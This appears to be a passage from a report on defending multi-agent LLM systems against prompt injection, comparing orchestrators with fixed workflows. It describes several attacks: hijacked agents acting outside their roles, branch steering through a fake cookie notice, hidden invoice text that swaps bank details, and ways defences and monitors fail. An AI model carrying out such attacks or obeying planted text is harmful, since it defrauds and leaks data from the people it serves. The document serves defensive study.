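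Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which separates messages between agents into instructions and data. The orchestrator can tell the notification agent to send a summary to Julie, but the summary travels through the data channel, where the receiving agent's privileged model can't read it. They tested multi-CaMeL with five models on tasks adapted for multiple agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

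The small difference between 0.2% and 0.0% matters because an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target it, as the Slack example shows. The separate channels are therefore a better reason for confidence than the benchmark score. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer legitimate tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran Naik and colleagues' data-leak attack against agents that each used CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials. The planted text could not make the database agent add a query for private records. Five trials is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from CaMeL's design.

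### What a plan made in advance gives up

Good results for these defences partly reflect tasks that are easy to plan. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and remained useful. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes and average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it relies heavily on its initial plan.

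Their tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A system has to follow that instruction to finish the purchase, but it then needs some way to tell a real login request from a fake one, and the difficulty of doing so also makes control-flow hijacking possible.

A planner can prepare for surprises by writing branches in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Their planner never saw the screen, so it wrote branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or an already open browser. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

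Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the protection, the protected system completed 62 within five attempts but only 31, or 28%, on the first. The first-attempt rate matters more to a user who needs an email sent once, correctly.

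Attackers could also exploit the added branches. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices. The attacker misled the system about which planned step to take, without adding a new one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It succeeded even against defences that compared the screen with the page's code or consulted another model.

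Restricting individual tool calls can also make a system less useful. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which compares each call with a least-privilege policy. Progent reduced a measure of usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the study had figures. A control modelled on CaMeL reduced usefulness less but barely changed the attack success rate. These results apply only to the study's own adaptations of the two systems, but Li and colleagues also found a sharp loss of usefulness with Progent, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate permissions for a large set of tools.

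### Four defences in a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a combination of defences on a system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed five workers, which retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and produced the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on three models from 2024. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. For each kind of attack, they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

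The first defence was to sign every message and record which agents had contributed to it, so that the receiver could reject forgeries. The second checked the format and length of messages at each agent's boundary and used a trained classifier to look for planted instructions. The third used software outside the model to restrict each agent to the tools its role required. The fourth used a monitoring agent to compare messages with the expected pattern of communication.

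The table shows success rates in per cent, grouped by where the attack entered or what it targeted. The last column is calculated from the other four, weighted by the number of attacks in each group.

| Defence | User's request | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
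| Boundary checks | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Tool limits | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Monitoring | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Paul and Nandy report that the combination cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results by group give 3.2%, as the table shows, so one of the published figures appears to be wrong, though the improvement is large either way.

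Boundary checks lowered the average most, though they depend partly on a classifier that attackers could learn to fool. Tool limits lowered it least, but they stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. A misled agent could still write a false analysis, which counted as a successful attack, but it couldn't open a database that was closed to it. Tool limits could therefore be the most valuable defence for a company mainly worried about stolen records.

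The result for signing is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, not that its contents are safe. In the hijacks that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated, the system's own web-reading agent produced the misleading report, so its signature would have been valid. Paul and Nandy explain how signing prevents three of the four attacks on messages between agents. The fourth, which floods an agent with text, originally succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on it, the average success rate across the four attacks would be at least 7%, but they report 2.8%.

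The attacks were also weaker than those a determined attacker would use. Paul and Nandy refined them to get past the agents' written instructions, but used a fixed set against the new defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt might succeed more often, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

They did not measure how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. Their delay estimates assumed 15 messages per run. If each message were checked once and the errors were independent, about 30% of harmless runs of that length would have at least one false alarm. A company would need to know what happens after a false alarm, because if the checks stopped nearly a third of harmless runs, staff would probably switch them off.

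### Keeping secrets away from the workers

All these defences depend on the agents being unable to tamper with the software that enforces them. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) recommends assuming that the model will behave maliciously and containing the damage that it and its workers can do. In the paper, "orchestrator" means the software that runs the agents and stores their data, and "worker" means the environment that executes commands.

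If the machine that runs the office assistant's code runner also stores the database password, a hostile program can copy the password and query the database directly, without manipulating the orchestrator or getting a permit from the checkpoint. The company should keep passwords and signing keys in the orchestrator's software, on a machine that the code runner can't access. The code runner should receive only the files for its current job and return only the result.

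The passwords also have to stay out of the text that the orchestrating model reads, so that an attacker who misleads the model can't get it to reveal them. The surrounding software can add them when it makes an approved call.

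## Choosing between an orchestrator and fixed paths

Permits, narrow permissions and separate machines all take work to build, so a company should first check whether its task needs an orchestrator. That depends on whether someone can list the steps in advance, how often exceptions arise, whether the system reads untrusted content, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how serious a missed or delayed task would be.

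### Workflows and agents

In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic calls a system a workflow if predefined code determines its path through models and tools, and an agent if a model chooses that path. By this definition, the office assistant with an orchestrator is an agent, even though it contains five models. The rewired version is closer to a workflow, although models write its summaries and drafts.

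Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps is unpredictable. It adds that autonomy suits "trusted environments", but open-ended tasks often involve material from untrusted sources. It first advises using neither if something simpler works. For many applications, a single model call with good search results and a few examples is enough.

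*LLM-as-Code* (2026) goes further and argues that loops, branches and the order of steps belong in code, because a model that samples its output can't guarantee correct execution. This is convincing for a job such as checking forty suppliers one after another, where a model might stop at thirty-eight, but less so when the next step depends on what a supplier's email means, which code can't easily work out. Even then, a model can classify the email and code can choose the next step for each class.

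### How teams did by type of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with several kinds of team. Every design had the same tools and the same maximum computing budget. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers. Agents in a decentralised team debate each other directly. A centralised team has an orchestrator.

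The table shows average success rates in per cent. Some are calculated from the relative changes that the paper gives.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

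The centralised team came first only in financial analysis, where it beat the decentralised one by two points. Its workers could study a company's regulatory news, official filings and operations at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks depended on one another. A single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The centralised team had separate agents research the recipe and check the inventory, which used up the budget without helping. The centralised team also did worse than a single agent on a sixth set of tasks, which used a computer's command line (28% against 34%).

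Extra agents tended not to help once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the software and command-line tests. In the office tasks, however, the decentralised team improved slightly on a 63% baseline. The rule still gives developers an easy first step, measuring how well one agent does before building a team.

The newest models in the study date from 2025, and a current agent working alone will exceed 45% on more tasks. None of the agent teams followed a fixed workflow, so the results help decide when to add agents but don't compare an orchestrator with fixed paths. The AgentOrch tests come closer to that comparison. In those tests, models did better choosing each step as they went than planning everything beforehand.

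### What the error-amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report how much each design amplified errors relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 4.4 for centralised ones and 5.1 for hybrids, which combine an orchestrator with some direct links between workers. These figures look like strong evidence for an orchestrator that checks its workers' results.

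They can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, because the single agents already failed about half the time. The factor estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on the tokens (units of text) in the record of each run. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues use a different ratio,

*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single),

where *E* is the share of tasks that a design fails to complete. They put *A* at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates imply about 1.2 for independent teams and about 1.0 for centralised and decentralised ones. The averages hide a lot of variation. For the centralised team, *A* was 0.57 in financial analysis and 1.66 in Minecraft.

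In a separate count, teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. These teams included the decentralised ones, so the benefit seems to come from the checking, with or without an orchestrator. All of these errors were accidental, and a deliberate attack is harder to catch.

### Better organisation or a bigger budget

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a much larger benefit from an orchestrator. A lead agent plans the research, sends several workers to search at the same time and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. The multi-agent system also found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly and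 failed.

Kim and colleagues found almost no benefit from an orchestrator in web research. The most likely explanation is the token budget, which averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial and was the same for every design. Anthropic's team could use many more tokens. The company reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On a public test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

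*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. On questions that require combining several facts, a single agent with the same number of thinking tokens matched or beat five multi-agent designs, unless it had trouble using its context. Teams therefore make most sense when the material is too much for one agent and the answer is worth the extra cost. Anthropic advises against them for work where the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on one another. In 2025, it thought this included most programming.

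The case for multiple agents is weaker for routine office work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-executor pair on 729 tasks in business software. Splitting the work helped weaker models a little, but the single agent remained competitive and cost less.

Using fixed steps doesn't make extra model calls worthwhile either. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested three fixed procedures in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*: having models revise their own answers, choose among several answers, or debate. Averaged over five models, the largest gain on any type of problem was 4.6 percentage points over a well-prompted single call. The procedures used roughly two to four times as many tokens as a plain call and didn't help more on harder problems.

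An orchestrator also has to decide what each worker needs to know, and most models do this badly. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) tested 33 models by giving them a mixture of relevant and irrelevant information and having them brief the agents in 110 scenarios. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. On average, the models leaked information roughly twice per scenario. With fixed paths, a programmer makes these decisions once and can check them before anything runs.

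### Requests outside the workflow

The main objection to predefined workflows is that they fail on requests nobody planned for. Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* that, for an assistant that may receive requests about anything, calling every agent each time is wasteful, while calling a fixed few "is guaranteed to fail for out-of-scope tasks".

The objection that fixed paths can't handle unexpected requests is right for a general assistant. A company that wants to process invoices has a narrower job, and its workflow is working correctly if it stops and alerts someone when it receives a complaint or a job application. How much the objection matters depends on how often such messages arrive and how long they can wait.

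An orchestrator can fail on unexpected requests too, and its failures may be harder to notice. In an example from the same paper, an employee reports that a badge doesn't work. The office management agent should handle this, but its description doesn't mention badges. The orchestrator may well choose technical support, because "doesn't work" sounds like a computer problem. Listing every possible request in the descriptions would fix such cases, but Trombino and colleagues warn that it could put sensitive information into the orchestrator's prompt. They propose that the orchestrator instead ask each agent whether it can help and receive only a yes or no.

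Workflows also fail because their designers leave out the exception path. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting applications, and found that structured fallback paths, alerts for particular failures and human approval were all relatively uncommon. These were shared templates, and a company might add safeguards before using one. A missing exception path also doesn't show that fixed workflows are unable to handle exceptions.

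A company that doesn't know its exception rate can measure it by running the fixed workflow for a month and counting the cases that a person has to handle.

### An orchestrator with a menu of workflows

In a mixed design, an orchestrator reads the request and chooses one of several workflows that people have written. It can't add a step or connect two workflows. It should always have the option to send the request to a person, because an orchestrator that has to choose a workflow will sometimes choose a bad one.

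Planted text can still influence which workflow the orchestrator chooses, so the designer should assume that an attacker can start any workflow on the menu. The designer should remove any that would do serious harm if they ran at the wrong time. The source of a workflow's values also matters. If the "reply to supplier" workflow takes the recipient from the original email, a manipulated orchestrator can trigger an unnecessary reply but can't send it to an outsider.

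*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a related system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month at Microsoft. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. It can read freely but needs a person's approval to make any change. After at least ten successful runs, with no safety violations and the same sequence of actions in 90% of them, the system can turn the agent's method into a workflow with fixed steps, where a model only interprets or classifies. After 50 more successes and a human review, ordinary code can replace the model completely.

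Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% used fixed steps with some help from a model, and agents still led 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%. This is one company's experience with no controlled comparison, but it suggests that exceptions can remain common even after months of writing workflows for them.

The system also moves work back towards models when a workflow breaks. After a firmware update changed the format of some output, the code could no longer read it, so a model took over until the new version proved reliable. This helps after a legitimate update, but an attacker who could make a workflow fail might use the same feature to bring back a model, which is easier to mislead. Malik's criteria cover reliability but not deliberate attacks.

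### Counting agents and counting permissions

A design with more agents is not necessarily more dangerous. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found little connection between the number of agents in a system and what that system may do. The October 2026 review covers 39 studies of language models that help run services spread across data centres and devices nearer to users. It uses "orchestration" to mean deciding where software runs, how to configure it and how to repair it.

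Some of the systems had several cooperating agents and elaborate planning but could only make recommendations. In another, a small model running locally wrote repairs that a separate component applied. Wu and colleagues therefore ask who may choose an action, authorise it, carry it out and recover if it goes wrong. In most of the systems, models interpreted information or proposed actions, while other components made the final decisions. Even the models with the most authority had explicit limits on their tools and actions.

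The review is better evidence about how engineers divide authority than about whether that division withstands attack, because Wu and colleagues found that few of the studies tested for poisoned data, hijacked tools or agents that gained extra privileges.

### Putting the conditions together

One can combine the conditions into a rough comparison. An orchestrator is worth adding to a fixed workflow when

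*e* · *s* · *c* > *h* · *D* + *k*.

Here *e* is the share of tasks the workflow can't handle, *s* is the share of those the orchestrator would resolve, and *c* is the cost of leaving such a task to a person. On the other side, *h* is the added chance per task that the orchestrator causes serious harm, *D* is the damage, and *k* is the extra running cost. Untrusted content raises *h*, and irreversible actions raise *D*.

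Suppose 10% of a company's invoices need special handling, and an orchestrator could resolve 80% of those, saving $15 of staff time on each. The savings would average $1.20 across all invoices. If a fraudulent payment would cost $45,000, the orchestrator would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than one such payment per 37,500 invoices, even if it cost nothing to run.

No published experiment comes close to measuring a rate this low. A company would need more than 110,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and an attacker who adapts could still succeed more often than the trials suggested. When *D* is large, limiting the damage is therefore safer than relying on an estimate of *h*.

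The three cases below differ on most of the conditions:

| Condition | Invoices by email | Web research | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps known in advance | Yes | No | Partly |
| Exceptions | Occasional | Constant | Frequent |
| Untrusted content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions reversible | Rarely, once money has left | Yes, if tools only read | Some of them |
| Cost of delay | Usually low | Usually low | High |

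### Approving invoices that arrive by email

Invoice processing suits a fixed workflow. An example procedure in *TRACE* (2026) includes checking that the supplier is on an approved list, matching the invoice with the purchase order and the receipt, checking it against the contract, and sending it to a manager for approval. Most of these steps are comparisons, which ordinary code does well.

The company needs only one model, with no tools, to read the invoice and fill in fields such as the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. Code then does the checks. *A2AS* (2025) describes an attack in which hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The workflow can prevent this by ignoring any account number in the invoice and paying only the account already on file. An employee confirms any change of account by calling a number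 the company already had.

A stranger could still get the model to misread the amount, but checking it against the purchase order should catch that. Anything that doesn't match goes to a person. This adds a delay, which rarely matters for an invoice due in thirty days.

A higher exception rate could change this decision. If half the invoices led to disputes that required searching old emails and contracts, an orchestrator with read-only access could investigate them and prepare a summary for the manager. Payment would stay on the fixed path, because a stolen payment would be just as hard to recover.

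### Open-ended web research with read-only tools

Research is the best case for an orchestrator. As Anthropic points out, each discovery can change what to look for next, so nobody can set the path in advance. A misled orchestrator with read-only tools might waste time or return a wrong answer, but it can't send email or alter a record.

The design should still start with a single agent and add workers only when a question splits into independent parts. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 workers for a simple query. Its developers then added guidelines to the prompt that called for one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four workers for comparisons and more than ten for complex research. Code could enforce a maximum number of workers.

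The remaining danger is a false answer, because anyone can publish a web page. The final agent should receive the original passages as well as the workers' summaries, and the user should get links to the passages. If an important decision depends on the answer, someone has to open the links and check it.

Access to private data would change the decision. An agent that can read both company files and the open web can leak the files through the web addresses it requests. In that case, the company should run file research and web research in separate sessions, with no path from the files to the web. An orchestrator could still direct the work within each session.

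### Responding to a network intrusion

When an intruder is already inside a company's network, waiting for a person may be the most harmful option. The investigation is hard to plan because intruders change their methods, but many of the responses are standard, such as disconnecting a laptop, blocking an address or suspending an account. The mixed design suits this case because an orchestrator can investigate with read-only access, then choose from a list of fixed responses.

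The software should run the reversible responses at once and send the rest, such as wiping a server, to a person. Wu and colleagues describe one such system, which responds automatically to lower-risk threats and leaves higher-risk ones for experts to investigate. The software should also check that the response worked. In another system they reviewed, for handling faults in computer services, the model's repair plans completed 71.9% of their tasks but fixed the problem only 25% of the time.

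The evidence is untrusted too, because an intruder can write text into the logs through usernames, file names and web requests. That text might cause the orchestrator to dismiss a real alarm, so closing an alert needs as much protection as any other action. For the most serious alerts, a fixed rule should disconnect the affected machine regardless of the orchestrator's decision. The intruder might also provoke so many responses that the company shuts down its own network. A limit on how many machines the software can disconnect in an hour would reduce the damage, and a person would have to decide whether to disconnect more.

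This design might need to change where a false alarm could do more harm. An employee whose office laptop is disconnected by mistake loses an hour or so. On a hospital network, the machine might be monitoring a patient, so even a reversible response should wait for someone who knows what the machine is doing. The orchestrator could still investigate and recommend a response, but the hospital would need staff on call at all hours to approve it.
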